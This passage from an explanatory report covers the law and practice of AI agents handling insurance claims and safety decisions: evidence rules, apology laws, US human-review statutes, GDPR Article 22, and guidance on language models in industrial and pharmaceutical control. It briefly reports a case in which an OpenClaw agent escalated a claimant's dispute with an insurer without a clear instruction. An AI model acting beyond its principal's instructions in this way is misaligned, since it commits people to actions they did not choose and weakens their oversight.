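Rule 408 applies only if the claim is in dispute. The agent's email concedes both fault and the full amount, which leaves little to compromise, and adding "for settlement purposes only" at the top would not necessarily change that. Suppose the email had instead said, "We do not accept that our driver was at fault, but we offer $12,000 to settle the claim." The claimant could not use that email to prove that the company was liable, because it disputes fault and proposes a compromise.

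Rule 409 separately covers offers to pay medical expenses. If the agent wrote "we will pay your hospital bill because our driver braked too late", the offer to pay could not be used to prove liability, but the remark about braking could. Both rules apply in federal courts, but most van accident cases would go to state courts, where the rules are often similar but not identical.

### What can the insurer refuse to pay?

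Insurers want to control the defence of claims they may have to pay. A standard American policy for business vehicles therefore bars the policyholder from taking on an obligation or making a payment without the insurer's consent, except at the policyholder's own cost. British motor policies often prohibit admitting fault as well. Saying "we will pay" takes on an obligation under the American wording, but saying "our driver braked too late" might not break the condition because it isn't a promise.

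In the van example, the company can settle claims of up to $25,000 itself, so a promise of $18,400 does not require the insurer's consent. But suppose the driver never signs a settlement, the injury turns out to be worse than expected, and the claim grows to $60,000. The insurer would owe the $35,000 above the company's $25,000 share, and would have to defend a claim in which the company had already admitted fault. If the policy prohibits admissions, the insurer could argue that the agent's email breached the policy, using much the same reasoning as the driver to attribute the email to the company.

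The cost of a breach depends heavily on where the company is. In *Travelers v. Stresscon* (2016), the Colorado Supreme Court held that an insurer could refuse to cover a settlement made without its consent even if it could not show that the settlement had harmed it. The Texas Supreme Court had ruled the other way in *Lennar v. Markel* (2013), letting a homebuilder that repaired houses without its insurer's consent keep its cover because the insurer had not shown harm. If courts treated admissions the same way, the delivery company could lose the full $35,000 in Colorado, but nothing in Texas unless the insurer proved that the email had damaged its position.

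Australian law usually produces a result in between. Under section 54 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, an insurer generally cannot refuse a whole claim because of something the policyholder did after buying the policy, if that act did not cause the loss. But it can reduce its payment by the amount of harm the act caused it. If the insurer showed that it could have settled for $50,000 without the admission, it could deduct $10,000 and pay $25,000.

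In Germany, section 105 of the Insurance Contract Act invalidates any term that frees a liability insurer from paying because the policyholder admitted or paid a claim without the insurer's consent. The insurer still does not have to pay more than the policyholder actually owed. In Britain, a motor insurer cannot use a breach of the policy after the accident to avoid paying for injuries that compulsory insurance covers, but the policy may allow it to recover the money from the policyholder.

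Other insurance may cover an agent's mistakes. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a 2026 article for actuaries, Li imagines an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li classifies this as a risk for errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, but considers how to price such risks unsettled. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched policies in May 2025 that cover court claims over underperforming AI products. The agent's supplier is less likely to pay, because standard contracts usually leave the customer with the cost of an agent's actions, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm recommends human review of any action with legal or financial consequences.

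### When does an apology admit fault?

A company that says nothing to protect itself legally may make a settlement harder to reach, because an injured person may want an apology. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to pay their medical costs. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer. This rose to 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, but fell to 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy.

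The choices were hypothetical, and the apology came from the person who had caused the injury. An apology from an AI agent might work less well. Still, the result is awkward for companies because the most effective type of apology was the one that admitted fault.

Many jurisdictions have passed laws that reduce the legal risk of apologising. Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code protects expressions of sympathy about the pain, suffering or death of someone in an accident, but not statements of fault. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 goes further. It protects apologies even when they admit fault or are made on someone's behalf, and prevents an apology from affecting insurance cover, regardless of the policy's terms. In England, section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 provides only that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, so a court can still consider what the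 apology contained.

The following sentences show how the California and British Columbia laws would probably apply to the van accident:

| Sentence in the email | California | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry that you were hurt." | Protected | Protected |
| "We are sorry about your car." | Probably not protected, because it concerns property, though it admits very little | Protected |
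| "We are sorry that you were hurt. Our driver braked too late." | The first sentence is protected, but the second can be used as evidence | The apology is protected; the company would have to argue that the second sentence is part of it |
| "We are sorry, this was our fault." | The admission of fault can be used as evidence | Protected, including the admission |
| "The van's brake inspection was overdue." | Not protected | Probably not protected, because it is a fact without an apology |
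| "We will pay $18,400." | Not protected as an apology | Not protected as an apology |

Sympathy becomes an admission when the writer adds a cause or accepts blame. An agent can do this while trying to sound less stiff, for example by changing "we are sorry that you were hurt" to "we are sorry for hurting you". Companies could let agents send a short, fixed message of sympathy and leave fuller apologies to people, who can first consult a lawyer or the insurer. In British Columbia, companies have much less legal reason to withhold a full apology.

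Protecting only expressions of sympathy may not reduce lawsuits. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) used medical malpractice claims to study American apology laws and found no general reduction in malpractice risk. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued. A patient who hears an apology may learn for the first time that something went wrong. That is less likely after a car accident, because the other driver already knows about the collision, but an apology could still reveal something they didn't know, such as an overdue brake inspection.

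### AI systems on both sides of a claim

The other driver may also use an AI agent. Morgan (2026), in *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?*, describes Mighty, a New York company whose software negotiates injury claims for consumers. The software collects the accident report and medical records, estimates the claim's value, sends the insurer a demand and asks for an offer. Mighty's founder, Joshua Schwadron, says no humans are involved on Mighty's side and that insurers often disclose that their replies may be AI-generated. If the negotiation fails, the software refers the consumer to a lawyer.

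Mighty is free for consumers, while Schwadron says lawyers usually take 33% to 40% of a settlement. A 33% fee on an $18,400 settlement would be $6,072, leaving the driver $12,328. The driver would therefore do better by accepting $14,000 without a lawyer, and the delivery company would save $4,400. This comparison assumes that a lawyer would not have obtained more than $18,400, and Schwadron has a commercial interest in it.

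A claimant's agent can also act without a clear instruction. Li mentions a reported case in which an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened its investigation. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent did and why. An insurer that receives an acceptance from such an agent may reasonably want to confirm that the claimant knows about it.

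Mighty's software works with the consumer on the insurer's offer, and the right to give up the claim belongs to the consumer. On the other side, the insurer or, in the van example, the delivery company's manager grants the authority to accept. American electronic-contract law does not require either person to review the final exchange. If the manager tells the agent to settle for anything up to $18,400, the agent can choose to accept $16,000 and bind the company without relying on apparent authority, because the manager approved that range.

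The company in the example does not let its agent approve its own proposals, so the agent would have to bring the $16,000 back to the manager. The company could also state in its first email that only a named manager can accept a settlement. As in the New Mexico case, a claimant who knows about this limit would find it hard to rely on apparent authority, although the claimant's argument would be stronger if the company routinely honoured deals its agent had made. If the driver's AI agent reads the notice but never passes it on, a court may have to decide whether the driver knew about the limit.

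## Which claim decisions must a person make?

Most laws on AI in insurance claims let an insurer use software to help with any decision, and often to approve a claim, but require a person to make or approve an adverse decision. Most of these laws cover only insurers, and many only health insurance, so they would not bind the delivery company in the van example when it handles a claim itself. European data-protection law could bind it, because that law applies to almost any organisation that makes decisions about people.

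One reason is that claimants usually find it harder than insurers to recover from a mistake. Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington State's law, gave a different reason in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). She thinks only physicians should be able to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm. Her reason would still apply even if software made fewer mistakes than physicians.

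### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. The insurer may refuse because it considers the treatment medically unnecessary, and most of the new AI laws concern such refusals. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, in addition to six that already had them.

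The weakest common wording bars an insurer from using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) applies this test to decisions that deny, delay or downgrade a request on grounds of medical necessity. It does not specify what else must contribute to the decision. A doctor's 20-minute review of the patient's records would satisfy the test, but an insurer could argue that a clerk clicking "confirm" would too, or even a second check by non-AI software.

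Iowa adds a stronger rule for requests made from January 1, 2027. If a physician requested the treatment, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty may deny or downgrade the request, and that physician must sign a statement of the specific reasons. Someone other than that physician must decide any appeal. Only the sole-basis rule covers delays, so an insurer needs more than an AI's output to delay a request, but it doesn't need a physician's decision.

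The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) also combines the two tests. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. AI may contribute to a decision to delay or change care, but it may not be the "sole means" of making it. The law expressly allows algorithms to approve requests. It also gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer an ordinary electronic request and one day to answer an urgent one, so they cannot hold possible denials until a physician has time to review them.

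Georgia's wording comes closest to an approval gate. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars coverage decisions "based solely on" AI or other software tools. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) explain in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that AI may contribute to decisions, but a licensed healthcare provider must review and approve an adverse one. Requiring a person to *make* the decision may be little stricter in practice than requiring a person to *approve* it, because a physician can make a decision by signing the software's draft unchanged.

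Since 2025, Illinois has allowed only a "clinical peer" to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary and has barred insurers from relying solely on an automated process, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from a health-policy research organisation. A second Illinois law and one in Indiana deal with downcoding, in which an insurer pays less by replacing the billing code on a claim with one for a cheaper service. Indiana's law also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims unless a provider or billing professional reviews them, as Silverboard and colleagues note.

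| Law | In force from | What the insurer may not leave to software alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, clinical-peer rule | January 1, 2025 | Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary | A clinical peer makes the refusal |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Denying, delaying or changing care | A licensed health professional makes any refusal based on medical necessity |
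| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 1, 2026; stronger rule for requests from January 1, 2027 | Denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds | From 2027, a physician or clinical peer decides on a denial or downgrade and signs the reasons |
| Indiana, HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Downcoding a claim | A health professional reviews the medical record |
| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Coverage decisions | A licensed provider reviews and approves an adverse decision |
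| Illinois, SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | Downcoding a claim | A person reviews each downcoding decision against the billing guidelines |

Neither Washington nor Iowa sets a minimum time for the review, although patients have already sued insurers over reviews they say were rushed. Neither state requires the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation. Utah comes closer to requiring this. From January 2027, health professionals there must base refusals on their own medical judgement, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations", as Silverboard and colleagues put it.

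KFF points out that almost all of the laws concern refusals based on medical necessity, and do not necessarily cover a decision that the policy excludes a treatment. An insurer might therefore need a physician to decide that a patient does not need an operation, but not to decide that the policy excludes it. Software can also misapply an exclusion, which could deny the patient the same operation.

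### Florida's HB 527

Florida's HB 527, the most detailed American draft for general insurance, never became law. It would have covered most insurers, including home and car insurers, as well as workers' compensation. The final text, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), allowed insurers to use AI to recommend approving, reducing or denying a claim, but required a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to reduce or deny one.

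If AI had helped to process the claim, that person had to do three things before reducing or denying it:

1. analyse the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy independently of the AI
2. check the accuracy of the AI's output
3. determine that the policy did not cover the claim, or that the insurer should pay less.

Suppose a homeowner claims $9,000 after a pipe bursts, and an agent recommends refusal because the policy excludes slow leaks. The claims handler would have had to look at the photographs and the plumber's report, read the exclusion, and check whether the agent had described the damage correctly. Reading only the agent's summary would not have been enough, although even a quick look at it might satisfy a sole-basis rule.

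But the bill did not require the handler to finish the independent analysis before seeing the recommendation. It also did not define independence for cases where the agent chose which photographs to put in the evidence file. A handler who carefully reads the whole file may still not know about a document the agent left out.

A qualified person needed authority under Florida's insurance law to adjust or deny claims, and had to be able to use it on the particular claim. An insurer could not have met the requirement by having a junior employee with no power over the claim sign the refusal.

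The insurer would have had to record the person's name and title, the time of the decision, the reasons for it, and any information that came from AI. The policyholder would have received contact details and an identifying number instead of the name, so a regulator could have traced the decision without exposing the handler to an angry customer. The letter would also have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Every refusal letter would have contained that statement, so policyholders could not have used it to tell whether AI had done nearly all the work or none. The letter requirement would have covered only the company's own policyholders, not a driver claiming against someone else's car insurer.

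An earlier version of the bill also covered "algorithms", which it defined broadly enough to include a fixed formula, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). After the House dropped the word, an insurer could have argued that a simple payout formula did not trigger the duty of independent analysis. A person would still have had to make the decision, because that requirement applied whether or not the insurer had used AI.

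The Florida House passed HB 527 by 108 votes to 0 on March 5, 2026, but the bill died in the Senate's Rules Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's official record, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). A related Senate bill also failed. Some trade websites nevertheless describe HB 527 as law. Following its rules would be harmless in itself, but a company that relied on these websites might also assume that its Florida policyholders have rights they don't have.

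### The industry's objections

Associated Industries of Florida, a business group, opposed the bill in AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). Insurance trade groups commonly oppose such laws, arguing that existing law already covers the problem, since an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim is responsible whether an employee, a formula or an AI agent made the mistake. They also warn about cost and delay, since a second full analysis takes staff time and thousands of claims may arrive after a hurricane.

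The point about existing law is correct, but it concerns what happens after a refusal, and the sponsors of HB 527 wanted to stop some wrongful refusals before they were sent. The cost objection is harder to assess. House staff called the cost to companies "indeterminate" and gave no estimate. It would vary widely between claims. A handler could confirm in a minute that a policy had expired two years before a storm, but a dispute over a slow leak might take an afternoon.

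The staff analysis cites surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state insurance regulators coordinate. In these surveys, 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used AI or planned to. Insurers reported using it to analyse pictures of accidents, estimate what claims would settle for and detect fraud.

A House committee had already amended the bill in ways that would have made it easier for insurers to follow. The amendments clarified that a person had to review only refusals and reductions, allowed AI to generate recommendations, and replaced the handler's name in the letter with an identifying number. An insurer could therefore still have paid valid claims automatically after a hurricane and kept its staff for the others.

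### New Jersey and the regulators' bulletin

New Jersey is considering a simpler rule. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes A5494, which would prohibit insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026) reports that a state Assembly committee advanced a bill on AI in insurance claims on November 16, 2026. That bill is probably A5494, and the committee's vote does not make it law.

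How the state would count violations matters more than the penalty for each one. For an agent that wrongly issued 400 refusals, the maximum would be $2 million if each refusal were a separate violation, but $5,000 if the state treated the faulty system as one violation. A large insurer might hardly notice a $5,000 penalty.

Most American rules on AI in general insurance are less specific than either bill. In December 2023 the NAIC issued a model bulletin, a text that state regulators can adopt as guidance. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026, according to KFF. New Jersey did so in February 2025, as Anderson Kill's *New Jersey Adopts NAIC Protocol for Use of AI in Insurance* (2025) reports.

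The bulletin covers claims as well as pricing, for every type of insurance that states regulate. Insurers must make sure that decisions made or supported by AI comply with existing insurance law. They should also have written policies on AI, and controls that reflect the possible harm. When designing those controls, they should consider, among other factors, how much people take part in the final decision. Regulators may ask for test results and audits.

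The bulletin does not require a person to make any particular decision. In a state that has only the bulletin, an insurer could let an agent refuse car claims if the refusals were lawful and the insurer could show adequate controls. This lets insurers match the control to the risk, but it also means that a claimant cannot use the bulletin to demand that a person decide.

### Employer health plans and federal law

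Many American employers pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an administrator to process them. State AI laws usually do not protect people in these self-funded plans, because a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), overrides most state insurance rules for them. Most workers with employer health insurance are in such a plan, according to KFF. Two patients in Washington State could therefore have cards from the same insurer and receive the same refusal, but only the one whose plan is not self-funded would be entitled to a health professional's decision under the state's AI law.

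ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when an administrator uses AI. On appeal, federal rules require a different decision-maker, who must consult a health professional if the refusal rested on a medical judgement. Patients who never appeal do not get those protections. The department brought a case against one large administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without assessing whether each patient needed the treatment. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients.

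In Medicare Advantage, a federal programme that provides private health plans mainly for older people, a health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity. In July 2026 two members of Congress, both doctors, proposed a stricter rule, according to the Office of Congressman Herb Conaway's *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026). A physician would have to approve each AI-assisted refusal and attest to having used independent medical judgement.

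The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration's proposals would keep general state consumer protection laws, but KFF considers it an open question whether rules on insurers' use of AI would survive. In June 2026 two House members released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). A ban limited to development might not affect claims laws, because they regulate how an insurer uses AI rather than how another company builds it.

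Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal statute specifically concerns insurance.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an injury claim would normally have such effects. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data.

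If the van accident had happened in the EU, Article 22 could apply to the delivery company even though it is not an insurer. The other driver has no contract with the company, so the company could not rely on the contract exception to let its agent refuse the claim. The injury claim would also involve health data. Unless the other driver agreed to an automated decision or a national law allowed one, a person would have to decide the claim.

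Since 2018, Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has allowed a fully automated decision on an insurance claim if the decision grants the person's request. When the German government proposed the rule, it had in mind cases such as a motor insurer paying someone whose car its customer had damaged. The rule does not cover refusals or, on its natural reading, an automated offer of half the amount. A separate exception applies to medical bills under binding fee scales.

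A process can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. European data-protection regulators advise that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. The EU's highest court considered a related problem in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

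The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap. The applicant could ask the bank to explain the refusal, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

The same could happen in a claims department if an outside company gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and the handler refuses nearly every claim that scores above 80. Under the court's reasoning, the score may count as the decision, even though the handler signs the letter. The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it does not directly settle how to treat an insurer's own agent. But if handlers almost always adopt that agent's recommendations, a regulator could reach a similar result by asking whether the handlers are really involved in the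 decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for an insurer to automate decisions about its own policyholders. It would do little for the delivery company, which has no contract with the other driver. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change. The EU's AI Act does not include claims in its list of high-risk uses in insurance, which covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

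Britain has changed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on health data. If the accident happened in Britain, the delivery company could therefore let its agent decide the repair part of the claim with these safeguards, but it would have much less freedom with the injury part.

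Under the British test, a company gains little by adding a person whose involvement is not meaningful, because the decision still counts as automated and the safeguards still apply. If the involvement is meaningful, the claimant loses the specific right to ask for human intervention, because a person has already taken part. The claimant's rights therefore depend heavily on whether courts and the regulator find meaningful involvement when an approver reads the file but rarely disagrees.

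### Software that settles claims alone

American regulators accepted fully automatic settlement for some small claims well before companies used AI agents. Most states require at least some claims adjusters to hold a licence, but an NAIC guideline that many states have followed makes an exception for insurance on phones and other portable electronics. Unlicensed staff may enter these claims into an "automated claims adjudication system", which calculates the result and handles the claim through to "final resolution". A licensed person must supervise the staff, at most 25 per supervisor, and a licensed adjuster who is an officer of the business must certify the system.

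This exception departs from the usual pattern because final resolution can include a refusal. Regulators may have accepted this because a wrongly refused phone claim is seldom ruinous. The guideline defines the system as "preprogrammed", so it is less clear that the exception covers an AI agent that plans its own steps. The system must also follow the ordinary rules on paying claims.

The American insurer Lemonade advertised automatic claim payments. In 2016 it announced that its software had paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds, after running 18 fraud checks. In the 2020 filing for its share offering, Lemonade said its software resolved about a third of claims, by paying or declining them, without human intervention. In 2021, after critics accused it of judging claimants from their videos, the company stated that it never lets AI reject claims.

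Those statements are consistent if Lemonade had changed its practice, or if it did not count some automatic results as rejections by AI. For example, if a customer with a $500 deductible claims for a $300 bicycle, software can work out by subtraction that nothing is payable. People would disagree about whether this is a refusal or just arithmetic, so a company that promises never to refuse claims automatically should explain which results it counts as refusals.

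In Allianz's Project Nemo, a person decides even the small payments for spoiled food, while software handles about half of the company's German pet insurance claims without human involvement. Payment size is evidently not the only factor, although a money limit is the simplest way to divide claims between software and people. A company may also require a person to make the final decision because the system is new, and drop that requirement once it has enough results to judge the agent's accuracy.

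### Offers that are too low

A rule that lets software pay claims but not refuse them still allows an insurer to harm claimants by paying them too little. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims worth $1,000 each. If an agent wrongly refuses 100 of them, the claimants lose $100,000, and the rule would send each refusal to a person. If the agent instead pays all 1,000 claimants $900, they also lose $100,000, but a person might not review any of the payments. Most claimants will not notice the shortfall or will not think $100 is worth disputing.

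Insurers can underpay many people without refusing their claims. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that motor insurers would pay about £200 million to some 270,000 drivers after undervaluing their stolen or written-off cars. The insurers had accepted all of these drivers' claims, so a law that required a person to make the decision only when a claim was refused would not have helped them.

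Claimants' protection depends on small differences in wording. If New Jersey's bill covers only the decision to deny a claim, an insurer could argue that it doesn't cover a low offer. Florida's HB 527 covered decisions to "reduce a claim payment" or to deny part of a claim, and Indiana's law and the later Illinois law treat downcoding in a similar way. These rules work best when there is a figure to compare with the payment, such as a hospital's bill. If a homeowner sends photographs of a damaged kitchen and asks what the insurer will pay, an agent that offers $7,000 for $10,000 of damage has arguably not reduced a claim payment.

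Most American states already have a version of the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices, which bars insurers from forcing policyholders to sue by offering substantially less than they eventually recover. Regulators generally have to show that the insurer consciously disregarded the law or broke it often enough to amount to a general business practice. An agent that applies the same wrong repair cost to every kitchen leak could make such a practice easier to prove, because it leaves a consistent record. But someone has to examine that record, and a homeowner sees only their own offer.

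A company can close much of the gap in its own rules by treating any offer below the amount claimed as an adverse decision. If the delivery company's agent recommended paying $14,000 on the $18,400 claim, the manager would have to decide, as with a refusal. Where the claimant has not named a figure, the company could compare the agent's offer with the highest estimate in the evidence file, and have a person check a sample of the payments that match that estimate. It could also let the agent pay small amounts without asking the claimant to give up the rest of the claim. An underpayment then does less harm, because the claimant can still ask for more.

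## Which safety decisions must a person make?

Machines already make safety decisions without human approval. A circuit breaker cuts the current long before a person could, and automatic systems in chemical plants close valves while operators are still reading the alarm. A rule that only people may make safety decisions would make those plants more dangerous. A sensible rule for AI agents therefore needs a reason to treat decisions based on a van's maintenance file differently from decisions based on a boiler's pressure.

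### Automatic shutdown and judgement

Suppose a boiler is safe up to 12 bar of pressure, and its designers fit a switch that closes the fuel valve at 10 bar. Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip. The switch responds only to pressure and can only close the valve. An engineer can test it every year by raising the pressure and watching the valve. A person still made the safety decision by choosing 10 bar, and the switch applies it faster than the person could.

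Engineers can also estimate how often a trip will fail. International standards grade these systems by the probability that they fail when needed. In the second of the four grades, that probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. To reduce the risk, a plant may install three sensors and shut down when any two detect high pressure. If each sensor misses 1 dangerous event in 100, and they fail independently, at least two will miss the same event about 3 times in 10,000.

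A language model that reads a maintenance file and concludes that a van is safe is much harder to test. The file can contain any text, including a mechanic's abbreviation that nobody thought to try, so a thousand correct answers are limited evidence that the model will read the next file correctly. The model can also give different answers about the same file. Engineers usually build randomness into language models, according to December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies. A company can often reduce that randomness, but the model might still change its answer if someone puts the same records in a different order. Running three copies of the model helps less than adding two sensors, because all three copies may misread the same abbreviation.

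Calling a system "AI" does not settle whether a person must make the decision, because the agencies define AI broadly enough to include some conventional safety systems with fixed rules. A company can also use a fixed rule alongside an agent. In the van example, ordinary software could hold any van whose brake inspection is overdue, whatever the agent concludes about the brakes.

### Stopping the van and returning it to service

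The delivery company lets its agent keep a van off the schedule, but only a qualified person may return the van to service. This makes sense because wrongly holding a van costs far less than wrongly releasing one. Suppose a van in the yard costs $400 a day in lost deliveries, while an accident caused by bad brakes costs $2 million. Holding the van is worthwhile if the chance of such an accident that day is more than 1 in 5,000. Most vans held at this level of risk would not have had an accident, but the company should still want the agent to hold them.

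Before letting the agent release vans, the company would need evidence that the risk was below 1 in 5,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The company would therefore have to see 15,000 releases without a brake accident, which would take almost 29 years if it held ten vans a week.

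No mechanic has passed that test either. But a mechanic can take off the wheel and measure the brake pads, while the agent has to infer their condition from records. The case for having a mechanic decide would be weaker if the van had a well-tested sensor that measured the pads. A fixed rule could then reasonably release some vans, such as those held only because their pads might be worn.

The law already contains rules of this kind. Under EU machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button must only make it possible to restart the machine, not restart it. In the United States, an aircraft generally may not fly after maintenance until a certified mechanic, repair station or other authorised person or organisation has approved its return to service.

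American truck rules are similar. If a driver reports a defect that could make a truck unsafe, the trucking company "or its agent" must certify that someone has repaired the defect, or that it needs no repair, before anyone drives the truck again. "Agent" here means a person or firm acting for the company. A company that relied on that word to let an AI agent certify brakes would be taking a considerable risk. Like the brake rule for inspectors, this rule may not apply to a light delivery van.

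A rule that lets an agent stop an activity but not restart it works only if stopping is safe. An agent can safely keep a van in the yard, but not cut its engine on a motorway. At Three Mile Island, shutting off the cooling pumps made the accident worse. A company should therefore define the safe state, such as "parked in the yard", and allow the agent to move the van only towards it. The rule must also cover less obvious ways of restarting, such as changing the date the inspection was due.

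Unnecessary stops also cost money. If 1 van in a fleet of 1,000 has dangerous brakes, an agent that catches it but also holds 5% of the others will keep about 50 good vans in the yard. At $400 per van per day, that costs $20,000 a day, and the fleet manager will feel pressure to release the vans quickly. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A company should do this before letting its agent hold vans.

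### Industrial control systems

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance with help from agencies in five other countries. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment plants, and covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is advisory and does not cover a delivery company's maintenance records, but much of its reasoning applies to them.

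The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reason is that a model may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and may invent plausible data. Invented data can also mislead a person who makes the decision. For example, an operator who relies on a false pressure reading may open the wrong valve.

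Their other concerns include models that become less accurate when the plant changes, and answers that arrive too late to control fast-moving equipment. Engineers may also be unable to work out why a model gave a wrong answer, which makes it hard to prevent another. Better models could answer fast enough, but their mistakes might still be just as hard to explain.

The agencies do not object to all machine learning near equipment. They mention small predictive models that run inside some controllers and help detect faults or maintain a known safe state. Language models more often run on the business side, using data exported from the plant.

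The amount of oversight they recommend depends on whether the AI can act. One of their examples is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. Engineers can treat its output as a recommendation and put it through the plant's usual process for approving changes. A system that adjusts the controls itself needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice. The agencies advise operators to:

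- limit AI control of equipment without a person involved
- set safety thresholds, or use separate sensors, that bring in a person when something looks wrong
- send data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the control network
- record the AI's actions under an identity of its own
- prepare to switch back to conventional automation or manual control.

They also want staff to keep their manual skills and to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses. If an AI system reports that a pump is running normally, an operator can check a vibration sensor or listen to the pump. Similarly, the fleet manager can send a mechanic to look at the brakes. Without an independent check, the manager can only judge whether the agent's summary sounds convincing.

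### Europe's draft rule for medicine factories

European regulators proposed a firmer rule for medicine factories. The draft *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the draft, generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

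The draft allows models to make some critical decisions if they do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. An image-recognition model that met those conditions could reject cracked vials of medicine and accept the rest without a person checking each one. The manufacturer would first have to show that the model performed at least as well as the process it replaced. A person is still responsible for each batch, because EU law separately requires a specialist known as a Qualified Person to certify it before sale.

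Manufacturers could test a model less thoroughly if a person used its output to make the final decision. But they would have to monitor that person's training and consistency, and might have to review every output. Unlike most claims laws in the United States, this approach treats human approval as a process that can fail and needs testing.

Industry groups objected to a ban based on the type of model. ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical uses if manufacturers evaluated it rigorously and justified the risk. It argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical was too crude and that the draft did not explain what counted as a direct effect. ISPE also opposed routine review of every output and suggested using software to send only unusual results to an expert.

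*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), by the drug companies' trade association IFPMA, also criticises the draft as too restrictive. IFPMA suspects that regulators hold software to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with software. It accepts, however, that human oversight tends to weaken over time, and that automation bias may be more common with systems whose output seems human.

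The case for the ban is partly that language models fit badly with the draft's other controls. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes four problems:

1. A manufacturer may be unable to show that its test cases were not in the model's training data.
2. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation is just more output and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
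3. The probability a model gives to its next word is not the probability that its statement is true, so the model may not know when to answer "undecided".
4. The supplier may change a model without the manufacturer noticing.

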